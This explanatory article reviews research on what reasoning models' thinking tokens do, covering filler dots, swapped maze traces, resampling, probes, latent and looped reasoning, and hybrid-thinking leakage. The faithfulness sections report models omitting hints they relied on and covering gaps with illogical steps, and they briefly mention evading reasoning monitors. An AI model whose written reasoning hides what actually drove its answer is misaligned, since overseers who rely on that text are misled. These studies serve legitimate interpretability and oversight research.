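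In a shorter online version, Levy and colleagues apply this to the ninth Fibonacci number. The person could write 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Or they could add 10 to each number, write 11, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 23, 31, 44, and subtract 10 whenever they read the board. Both lists lead to the right answer, although the second looks wrong to anyone who doesn't know to subtract 10. Even the first list leaves out the additions that produced its numbers.

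The memory wipe in the comparison exaggerates how much the model loses, because a transformer also has access to the internal vectors for every earlier token, including work that never reached the text. The comparison is accurate with the correction in the online version's note, where the person rereads the board from the beginning each time and reconstructs the thoughts that led to each word.

The account shows that thinking tokens could work as a private code, but not that they usually do. Levy and colleagues go further, stating that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation of the computation. They base this on experiments in which models left out important influences or wrote irrelevant text and still answered correctly. Those experiments show only that the text can be unreliable. The paper also suggests a reason to expect ordinary meanings in many cases. A model learns from huge amounts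 of human writing, in which "147" nearly always means 147, and a private code would take extra work to maintain.

### Does the feedback loop amount to a new architecture?

A network that takes its own output as input is a recurrent machine, meaning that it repeatedly updates a stored state. If it can solve problems this way that it can't solve in a single pass, one could argue that thinking effectively changes the architecture, even though the layers stay the same.

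The theory supports this argument. Merrill and Sabharwal describe each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", and if the usual conjectures hold, the network with feedback is strictly more powerful than the network alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat generation as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each token and each copy's output connected to the inputs of later copies. A model that writes 2,000 tokens before it answers corresponds to a circuit of more than 2,000 copies, while a model that answers immediately starts its answer after one. An engineer who saw only the two circuit diagrams would probably call them different architectures. Scratchpads also serve the same purpose as the special networks with adjustable computation time that researchers used earlier, so it may seem arbitrary to call only those networks architectural.

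But the same loop runs whenever a language model writes. As Levy and colleagues note, a model generates its final answer in the same way as its reasoning. In a model with 60 layers, writing a 2,000-token short story also allows a chain of up to 120,000 steps, and later sentences of an answer can build on earlier ones. Kojima and colleagues improved accuracy by prompting models to answer step by step, without a thinking block. GPT-3 already had the loop in 2020, but it often gave its answer in the first few tokens, before the loop could help. Models have since learned through training to write useful working first.

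The loop can therefore count as part of the architecture of text generation, but it works the same way in thinking and answering. Thinking before answering adds sequential steps through the same network, just as a longer program runs more steps on the same processor.

The thinking block can hold as many intermediate results as the problem needs, while the answer often has no room for them. For example, the answer may be just "21", without the remainders that led to it.

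Each of those results still has to pass through a token, and Sheffield and colleagues count only the computation between written tokens. They therefore assign a model that thinks in ordinary text the same depth for a whole reply as for one forward pass. A network that returned its internal vectors to the first layer would have a much higher depth by this measure, but it would need a connection that an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

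## Does the wording of the thinking matter, or only the extra tokens?

The answer depends on the task. On long mathematical problems, the content of the thinking matters a lot, though its exact wording often doesn't. On problems with only a few steps, some large models improve even when dots replace the words of the thinking. On questions that mainly require recall, researchers can often predict the answer from the network's vectors when the thinking has barely begun.

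The words could play three roles. The model may use their content in later steps, as when it writes the remainder 147 and uses it in the next division. Replacing the words with dots should then remove the benefit of thinking. The words may instead only add tokens, each of which gives the network more vectors in which to compute things it never writes down. In that case, dots should work just as well. Or the network may compute its answer early and then write words that lead up to it, in which case cutting the thinking short should rarely change the answer.

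### Computing over dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers with 34 million parameters and four layers to solve a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to 00 when each digit is added separately and carries are ignored. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

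Models that wrote a row of dots before answering reached 100% accuracy, while those that answered immediately did poorly on longer lists, even with five times as many training steps. The dots can help because the puzzle splits into independent parts. The network can add 10 and 73 to get 83 at one dot and add other pairs at other dots. The next layer then checks whether any remaining entry completes a sum.

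The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums. They did not learn it from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Dots let the network do more calculations in parallel, but they can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Some newer models do. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models questions followed by dots, counting numbers or letters of the alphabet, with five examples in the same format. Neither model had any training in the use of filler. These are the accuracies without and with it:

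| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Ordered filler of any kind worked about equally well on Mozart-type questions, but scrambled numbers or letters scored about 10 points lower. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since those tokens can't attend to text that comes after them. A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained only slightly from filler on the letter task and nothing on addition.

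Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find out what the network computed at the dots. It applies the model's output layer to intermediate vectors to show which token each would produce if the network stopped there. In questions like the tungsten one, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

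The researchers then copied the stored vectors for the dots from one question into a second question, which added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The network therefore uses what it computes at the dots.

But this hidden work differs from a written derivation. In the equation example, the values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164, in that order. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for such problems, each value appeared in the vectors just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in successively later layers, as they did when the model answered immediately, but the work was spread over more positions. Dots seem to give the model more positions to work with in a single pass, without the feedback that written results provide.

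Filler can help reasoning models too. With an empty thinking block, Kimi K2.5 solved 31% of the equation problems without filler and 46% with it. When the researchers asked it to write the filler itself, it complied in 71% of attempts and again did better. So extra tokens can help even if they mean nothing to a reader. But all four tasks need only a few steps, so this doesn't show that dots could replace thousands of tokens of reasoning about competition mathematics.

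### Training on the wrong working

Another way to test the role of meaning is to train a model on working from a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path. For some models, each maze also came with a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace listed every square the algorithm considered and its estimated cost. For other models, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each one described a search through an unrelated maze.

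| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves with loops | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they mostly matched or outperformed the models trained on correct ones. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid search. Reinforcement learning with GRPO made this more common for the model trained on mazes with random walls and correct traces. Its accuracy on mazes of the same type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended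 on the path, so the model was not trained to keep its search valid.

Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. On the type of maze a model had trained on, harder mazes led to longer traces, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean that the mazes had the same order by difficulty and by trace length). On an unfamiliar type, the correlation was 0.02.

It is less clear why irrelevant traces help. They may give the network space for hidden computation, as dots do, or the extra text may help it learn about mazes during training. Comparing final accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations. When only some of the traces were swapped, accuracy at first fell below that of a model trained entirely on correct traces, which suggests consistent training text matters.

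The task may also make the trace less necessary. The model writes its path one move at a time, so the answer already records its progress through the maze, unlike a single-number answer.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, argues more broadly that researchers should not treat this text as a record of thought, because that leads them to assume that correct steps cause correct answers and that long traces reflect great effort. It points out that some researchers have celebrated longer traces as "learning to reason" while others have celebrated shorter ones as learning to reason efficiently. The maze experiments support its warning that a sensible-looking trace is not evidence of a sensible procedure, but they don't show that a trace's meaning is useless in general.

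### Do the maze results carry over to large models?

The wording matters only in part. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in the same three ways and report results largely consistent with those of the small models. But unlike a network trained only on mazes, a large language model has been trained on text in which numbers have their ordinary meanings, and it probably uses them with those meanings in its thinking.

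Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the training examples of a much larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions written by QwQ and on altered versions of those solutions. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
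| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the examples matters far more than their content. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, while wrong answers lowered scores by only about three points. Small differences in the table mean little because one of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems.

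The collapse to 2.7% shows that the content can't be arbitrary. Corrupting 70% of the digits did little harm because the correct digit still appears 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each wrong one only 7%. A model that learns these frequencies still gives the correct digit the highest probability. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, and the model learns to write meaningless numbers. The model trained on 70% random digits may therefore have written mostly correct numbers in its own thinking, so its good score doesn't show that it could reason with wrong ones.

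One variant is direct evidence against the idea that only the number of tokens matters. After training on examples with 67% of the steps deleted, the model wrote about nine times as many tokens as before and used words typical of reasoning models, such as "wait", 45 times as often. However, its average accuracy fell to 53.5%.

The two experiments changed different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the maze results. A swapped A* trace is still a coherent search for another maze, whereas shuffling a solution makes it incoherent. None of the variants in the table paired a problem with the complete working for a different problem.

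### Which sentences change the answer?

Researchers can also leave the training alone and intervene while a model is thinking. In resampling, they keep the thinking up to a certain sentence, let the model continue many times from that point, and record the answers. They then compare continuations that contain the sentence with continuations that have something different in its place. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures the sentence's importance as:

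importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the model is right 80% of the time either way, the importance is 0.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied this approach to two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. Changing a plan such as "Let me convert this to binary first" may lead the model to use a completely different method.

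That doesn't mean the calculations are unnecessary. If someone removes "1071 − 2 × 462 = 147", a competent model will probably work out 147 again a line later, so the measured effect of the removal will be small. *Thought Branches* found that reasoning models often bring back a removed idea. It therefore proposes a stricter measure, which compares the original answers only with answers from thinking in which the idea never reappears.

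The resampling results are hard to explain if the words matter only as extra tokens, because a plan and its replacement can be equally long yet lead to different answers. The results also show that the model uses the plan's meaning to some extent, since what follows usually depends on what the plan says.

### "Wait", "So" and jumps in information

Some single words seem to mark important moments in the reasoning. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues studied QwQ and five distilled versions of R1 working on competition mathematics problems. At each token, they estimated the mutual information between the network's current vector and its vector for the reference solution, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

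The estimate stayed low at most tokens but jumped at 0.5% to 5% of them, depending on the model. When the researchers converted the vectors at these peaks into words, the most common included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Base models without reasoning training had weaker peaks.

The information is in the vectors, so the words might only accompany it. Qian and colleagues tested this by preventing the models from writing the words. Accuracy on mathematics tests fell considerably, while banning the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect. They also ran the vectors at the peaks through part of the network a second time. This raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by a relative 20%, which suggests that the vectors themselves were useful.

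Writing a word such as "wait" probably makes a model more likely to check its earlier work next. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that in two small distilled models, more than 90% of the steps that began with "Wait" reflected on earlier work. Banning the word blocks the model's usual way of starting a check.

Li and colleagues removed sentences containing words like "wait" from their training examples, and the model's score fell by only about three points. This is compatible with the larger effect of banning the words, because a model trained without them can learn to check its work in other words, while a model that already relies on "wait" can't easily switch when the word is banned.

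More checking isn't always better, either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that these words can lead a model to verify the same result repeatedly, and *Oops, Wait* (2026) cites a report that removing them can make reasoning more efficient in some settings. The peaks thus mark places where the model may change course, whether or not the change is useful.

### Answers that are settled early

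The outcome of some decisions is fairly clear before the model has written anything. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether reasoning models refuse or comply with requests. They gave four open models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, thousands of harmful and harmless requests, and used four classifiers to label the final responses. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns a vector into a score, to predict these labels from the network's vector at the first token of the thinking.

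The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen request that ends in refusal higher than one that ends in compliance. For example, if two requests that end in refusal score 0.9 and 0.6, and two that end in compliance score 0.7 and 0.2, only one of the four pairs is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

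A second probe that received only the first word, without the vector, did little better than guessing. The signal became strong near the end of the prompt, before the model began to write.

Prediction alone doesn't prove that the thinking is unnecessary. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is fixed before anyone calculates it, but finding it still takes work. To measure what the thinking changed, Ri and colleagues cut thinking blocks short, sampled eight final responses from each fragment, and calculated 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refused. The value is 1 if half the responses refuse and 0.19 if 95% do. After the first 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2.

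They also compared replies with and without thinking. The usual outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Between 15% and 34% of the thinking blocks switched at least once between arguments for refusing and for complying, but most of these switches had no significant effect on the response.

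Wording at the start of the thinking can still have a large effect on the outcome, even though the model's own later arguments seldom do. One of the tested defenses inserts a short safety reminder there. It reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. All four models were of moderate size, and larger ones may behave differently.

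Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in decisions about whether to call a tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first thinking token. This early signal could also affect the decision. When the researchers pushed the network's vectors toward the opposite choice, the model changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and its thinking then often justified the new choice.

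Difficulty makes a big difference with factual questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and on GPQA Diamond, which requires several steps of scientific reasoning. They predicted the final answer at many points in the thinking in three ways: by applying a probe to the network's vectors, by making the model answer immediately, and by having a separate language model read only the text so far.

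On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before a choice appeared in the text. On GPQA, all methods started near chance and improved as the thinking went on. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. A value near zero means that the answer becomes readable from the text and from the network's vectors at a similar rate. For R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

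In one example, R1 began its thinking by writing that it needed to recall the term "New World Order", and it went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% from the start. In a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then switched at about the point where R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3.

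The text also changed course less often when the probe was confident throughout. It did so in 2.0% of steps in those MMLU replies and 4.5% in the others. This suggests that "wait" often reflects real uncertainty, although the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the text or the probe changed first.

However, a probe may pick up the word the model is about to write instead of a settled answer, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several named candidates, at the token just before the model mentioned a wrong one. A probe identified that upcoming name 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected from guessing.

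The same researchers found the reverse with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. So their warning doesn't overturn the MMLU results of Boppana and colleagues, who also got early answers from the model itself, but a successful probe still needs support from another test.

### Hints that the thinking leaves out

An answer can also come from something the thinking never mentions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied hints placed in the prompt. According to a summary by Brauer and colleagues, when reasoning models relied on a hint, their thinking disclosed this less than 20% of the time in many settings, though much more often in others.

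In a test of this kind, researchers usually ask the model the same question twice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which the second prompt adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and a random option the model didn't pick the first time. If the model switches to that option, the hint very likely affected the answer. Researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

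Later work found that how often a model acknowledges a hint depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a successor study of reasoning models, cites a test by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that omits one influence may therefore report another quite reliably.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found such omissions with naturally worded questions that had no planted hints. Models justified answers that came from an unstated bias, or used illogical steps to cover a gap in their reasoning. Thinking models did this less often than other models, but still did it sometimes.

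*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a hint might lead the model to a relevant fact, which it then writes down and uses. The text would omit the hint but include a step that the answer depends on. Hint studies mainly test whether the thinking reports every influence, which is a stricter standard than whether the model uses what it writes.

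### When the thinking must contain results

When Euclid's algorithm takes more divisions than the network can fit into its layers, the model has to write the remainders down, and filler dots can't replace them. The wording doesn't matter as long as the model can read the remainders back, so they could be in English, Chinese or an abbreviation.

Competition mathematics and long programming tasks are probably closest to this case. Li and colleagues' damaged examples fit it, since extra text without coherent steps did not help. The thinking is also most informative to an outside reader in this case. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need to write out their reasoning to succeed.

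A model needs much less written thinking to add two recalled numbers. It can find both in parallel and add them in later layers, so writing out intermediate results may help, but extra tokens alone can be enough. The model may need no thinking at all for easy recall, a clear refusal or a familiar choice of tool, and in these cases what it writes is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

A single thinking block can mix these cases. A model might restate the question, write down a remainder that the next line needs, and then spend a page checking an answer that is no longer in doubt. To find out which parts matter, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes, because a part can sound convincing without affecting the answer.

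## What would thinking built into the architecture look like?

Engineers could build thinking into a network by giving the thinking its own parameters, or by letting the network reason in internal vectors instead of text. Researchers have built small models of both kinds. Separate parameters make it easier to turn thinking off cleanly, although the choice of training data can matter more. In a model with 3 billion parameters, reasoning in vectors has nearly matched reasoning through short written solutions on school mathematics problems. Judging by published descriptions, large commercial models still write their thinking as tokens.

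### Reasoning that leaks into the answer

The case for separate parameters starts from reasoning leakage, where a model writes long or reflective working in its answer although thinking is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a 2024 AIME problem about a triangle inscribed in a circle. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty, then wrote "Wait — this is not correct" in the middle of its answer and ended with 51. With thinking on, it found the right answer, 113.

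A closed block doesn't stop the model from working through the problem afterward, which training has only made less likely. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no thinking mode:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.9%, 703 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens |
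| GPQA | 30.2%, 775 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens |

The older model never used words such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" on these tests. Qwen3-8B used them 646 times on MATH500 with thinking off and 83,703 times with it on. Turning thinking off therefore removes most of the reflection, but not all.

These two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained three models from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 examples each. One learned only from examples with thinking, one only from direct answers, and one from a mixture. On MATH500 with thinking off, the mixed model wrote 2,971 tokens on average and was right 77.4% of the time, while the direct-answer model wrote 430 tokens and was right 53.1% of the time. The leaked reasoning is a fault if the user wanted a quick reply, but it probably helped the mixed model find the answer.

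Wang and colleagues then looked for remedies that leave the network's design alone, and found four:

- More training examples. At 140,000, the average answer on MATH500 with thinking off was down to 776 tokens.
- Different questions for the two modes. Answers were shorter when no question appeared both with thinking and without it.
- A somewhat larger share of direct answers.
- Reasoning first, mixing later. With 20,000 examples, a model trained in this order wrote 870 tokens on MATH500 with thinking off, and a model trained on the mixture from the start wrote 2,214.

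Alibaba had trained Qwen3 in the same order, with thinking mode fusion after the reasoning stage. Training an ordinary transformer with a recipe based on all four findings cut its average answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the number of reflective words by 91%, from 5,917 to 522, with about the same accuracy.

The researchers suspect that the long thinking examples dominate the weight updates, leaving the model too little chance to learn the short style. They call this interpretation plausible but say they have not tested it separately.

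### Two sets of feed-forward blocks

The same group next changed the network. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that leakage persists because both modes use the same feed-forward blocks, which transform each position in the text separately. Their design puts two of these blocks in each layer, one for replies with thinking and one for replies without. The modes still share the attention steps, the table of token vectors and the output layer.

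A few lines of code find the last /think or /no_think in the prompt, ignoring any in the model's reply, and select the matching block in every layer for the whole reply. In a mixture-of-experts model, a trained router instead makes a new choice for each token.

During fine-tuning, an example with thinking updates the thinking blocks and the shared parts but not the other blocks. The finished model stores about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original, compared with twice as many for two separate models. It uses no more parameters per token than the original.

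Path-Lock Expert has separate parameters for replies with thinking and replies without it, but within a reply the same network generates everything, one token at a time, including the answer that follows the thinking. The separate parameters allow the two modes to differ, but both sets start as copies of the same block in the original model, so training has to create the difference. Before fine-tuning, the new model produced exactly the same tokens as the original in all 12 of the team's checks.

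The team fine-tuned the model on 27,000 examples of each kind. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers, and the team kept only those that were correct, fairly short and free of reflective words. For comparison, they trained an ordinary version of the same Qwen3-4B model on the same data with their earlier recipe. These are the results with thinking off:

| Test | Version | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflective words per answer |
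|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Fine-tuning alone | 35.33% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| AIME 2024 | Path-Lock Expert | 44.67% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| GPQA Diamond | Fine-tuning alone | 45.96% | 2,514 | 5.34 |
| GPQA Diamond | Path-Lock Expert | 45.86% | 736 | 0.23 |
| MATH500 | Fine-tuning alone | 83.28% | 1,040 | 0.15 |
| MATH500 | Path-Lock Expert | 82.36% | 702 | 0.05 |

Separate blocks made the answers shorter and less reflective on all three tests. They improved accuracy only on AIME, which has 30 problems, so the nine-point gain is about three problems. With thinking on, the two versions scored almost the same on AIME (61.33% for Path-Lock Expert and 60.00% for fine-tuning alone).

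An answer of 4,101 tokens is still long for a problem whose solution is one number, which suggests that the model kept working through the problems but used fewer words like "wait". The Qwen2.5-7B results show more clearly why counting such words can mislead. With separate blocks, the model's reflective words on GPQA fell from 3.22 per answer to zero, but its answers grew from 2,910 to 3,857 tokens. The team had removed these words from the direct answers it was trained on, so the model may have learned to reason without them.

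### Is leakage "fundamentally" architectural?

*Path-Lock Expert* concludes in its abstract that controllable hybrid thinking is "fundamentally an architectural problem". In its introduction and conclusion, it says only that the problem is partly architectural, and the introduction adds that the design doesn't solve hybrid thinking in general. The results support the narrower claim that the problem is partly architectural.

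Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the network. When the team trained Path-Lock Expert on an easier set of problems, its AIME accuracy with thinking off was 14.00%, compared with 44.67% on the harder set. The choice of data made a difference of 31 points with the same architecture, while separate blocks had added nine points. The harder set also caused slightly more leakage.

Leakage also depended on the starting weights. Models that had reasoned less in their answers before the change leaked less afterward. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning habits survive in the attention steps, which the two modes share. If so, complete separation would require two separate models.

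The starting model, a version of Qwen3-4B, is officially a non-thinking model, with no thinking block or switch. It still averaged 9,932 tokens per AIME problem and scored 63.3%, higher than either fine-tuned version with thinking off. It had learned to put its working in the answer.

All the models in these experiments had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model might keep the two modes apart more easily with a single set of blocks. Qwen3-32B responded correctly to its thinking flags in nearly 99% of tests, though these tests may not catch leakage within the answer. DeepSeek-V4 also uses the same parameters for both modes. Separate blocks can make a hybrid model better, but developers have built useful hybrid models without them.

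### From pause tokens to vectors

The other way to build thinking into a network is to remove the text. Pause tokens, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2023, are a partial step in this direction. The software inserts several copies of a special token before the answer, and the network processes them like any other input. Unlike the dots in the filler experiments, a pause token has a vector that the network learns for this purpose, but neither feeds a result back to the first layer.

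Coconut, a method from 2024, does return a result. Normally the first layer receives the vector of the token that the software has picked:

next input = vector of the chosen token

Coconut skips the choice and returns the vector that the last layer has just computed:

next input = last layer's output vector

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) describe how latent reasoning works in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* A marker after the question starts the reasoning. The network then runs a fixed number of times, six in their experiments, each time taking its previous output vector as input. Each vector can carry far more information than a written token. A second marker ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

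To train such a model, the developers first teach it to write out its reasoning and then remove the text in stages. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution has three steps:

10 × 3 = 30
5 × 8 = 40
30 + 40 = 70

The next stage of training replaces the first reasoning step with latent vectors. Later stages replace the second step and so on, until only the question, the vectors and the answer remain. Nothing specifies what the vectors should contain, so the model has to learn useful ones from their effect on the text that follows.

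A related method, CODI, trains a written reasoner and a latent one together. It pushes one of the latent reasoner's vectors toward the corresponding vector in the written reasoner. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested both methods on GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters:

| Model | School mathematics | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 16.8% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| Writes its reasoning | 41.6% | 99.3% | 74.2% |
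| Coconut | 33.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 95.1% | 81.6% |

PrOntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles in which the model has to follow a chain of statements such as "every A is a B". ProsQA has more chains that don't lead to the answer, and Coconut did much better on it than a model that writes out its reasoning.

However, the latent vectors may not be responsible for these results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent phase early and checked whether the answer changed. In one arithmetic problem, the correct answer was 55. The model answered 85 after zero or one vectors, 55 after two, 165 after three, and 55 again after four or more, so it needed at least some of the vectors to solve this problem. But on the logic puzzles, the latent models often gave the same answer without any vectors.

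Much of Coconut's lead on ProsQA therefore probably comes from its unusual training, which taught the network to solve the puzzles in a single pass. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the puzzles may also be too easy to show what the vectors can do.

### Running the same layers again

Coconut returns a vector only at the end of a complete forward pass. A looped transformer repeats some of its layers before it outputs a token. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, describe the usual design in three parts:

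e = P(x)
hₜ₊₁ = R(hₜ, e)
probabilities = C(h_T)

The first group of layers, P, turns the text x into vectors e. The middle group, R, updates internal vectors h and runs T times with the same weights. The last group, C, turns the final h into probabilities for the next token. Suppose P and C have 2 layers each, R has 10, and T is 8. Each token then passes through 2 + 8 × 10 + 2 = 84 layers, although the model stores the weights of only 14.

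Geiping and colleagues built a recurrent-depth model of this kind in 2025. Its internal vectors start as random noise, and its middle layers receive the input e again on every loop. The number of loops varies at random during training so that the model doesn't depend on a fixed number. Ouro, a family of looped language models that Zhu and colleagues introduced the same year, supplies the input only on the first loop and adds a component that learns when to stop looping.

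Looped models learn by predicting the next token of ordinary text, so they don't need examples of written reasoning. The loop runs for every token, whether the token belongs to a thinking block or an answer. It makes the network deeper without giving it a separate thinking phase. A looped model can also write a thinking block, as other language models can.

Each additional loop increases the computation and memory needed for training, because the software has to work back through every loop to adjust the weights. According to Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, Geiping and colleagues reported that training a recurrent model can take about as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size. Training can also become unstable, and accuracy can fall if a model runs more loops in use than it did in training.

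Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's own design, called an Attractor Model, repeats its update until the vectors almost stop changing. Similarly, repeating the rule "add 4, then halve" from 0 gives 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, approaching 4, which the rule leaves unchanged. A 770-million-parameter Attractor Model did better than an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text. Because Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad were promoting a rival to earlier looped models, others should check their comparisons with those models.

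They also found that the first part of their network learned to guess very close to the final result. After training, they could remove the loop with little loss. As with Coconut on the logic puzzles, the extra computation apparently helped more during training than when running the trained network.

### Latent reasoning at 3 billion parameters

Latent methods had kept up with written reasoning only in very small models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, attribute this partly to training that gives the vectors no clear target. Their method, LOTUS, combines pause-like tokens with a loop and supplies such a target. It works as follows:

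1. The software places 150 latent positions after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of a written solution.
2. The network processes all 150 positions at once. It adds the resulting vectors to the original inputs and runs again, for six loops in total.
3. The model writes its answer, with attention to the final vectors. It never converts them into words.

During training, the software does convert them. It applies the output layer to each final vector and compares the result with the matching token of a written solution. For Carmen's puzzles, the first block should yield "10 × 3 = 30", the second "5 × 8 = 40" and the third "30 + 40 = 70". Training minimizes the sum of two errors:

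L = L_answer + λ L_steps

L_answer measures how badly the model predicts the answer, L_steps measures how badly the vectors predict the written steps, and λ sets the weight of L_steps.

Fan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 385,000 school mathematics problems. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, next to the strongest earlier latent method in the same comparison:

| Model | Written reasoning | Earlier latent method | LOTUS |
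|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

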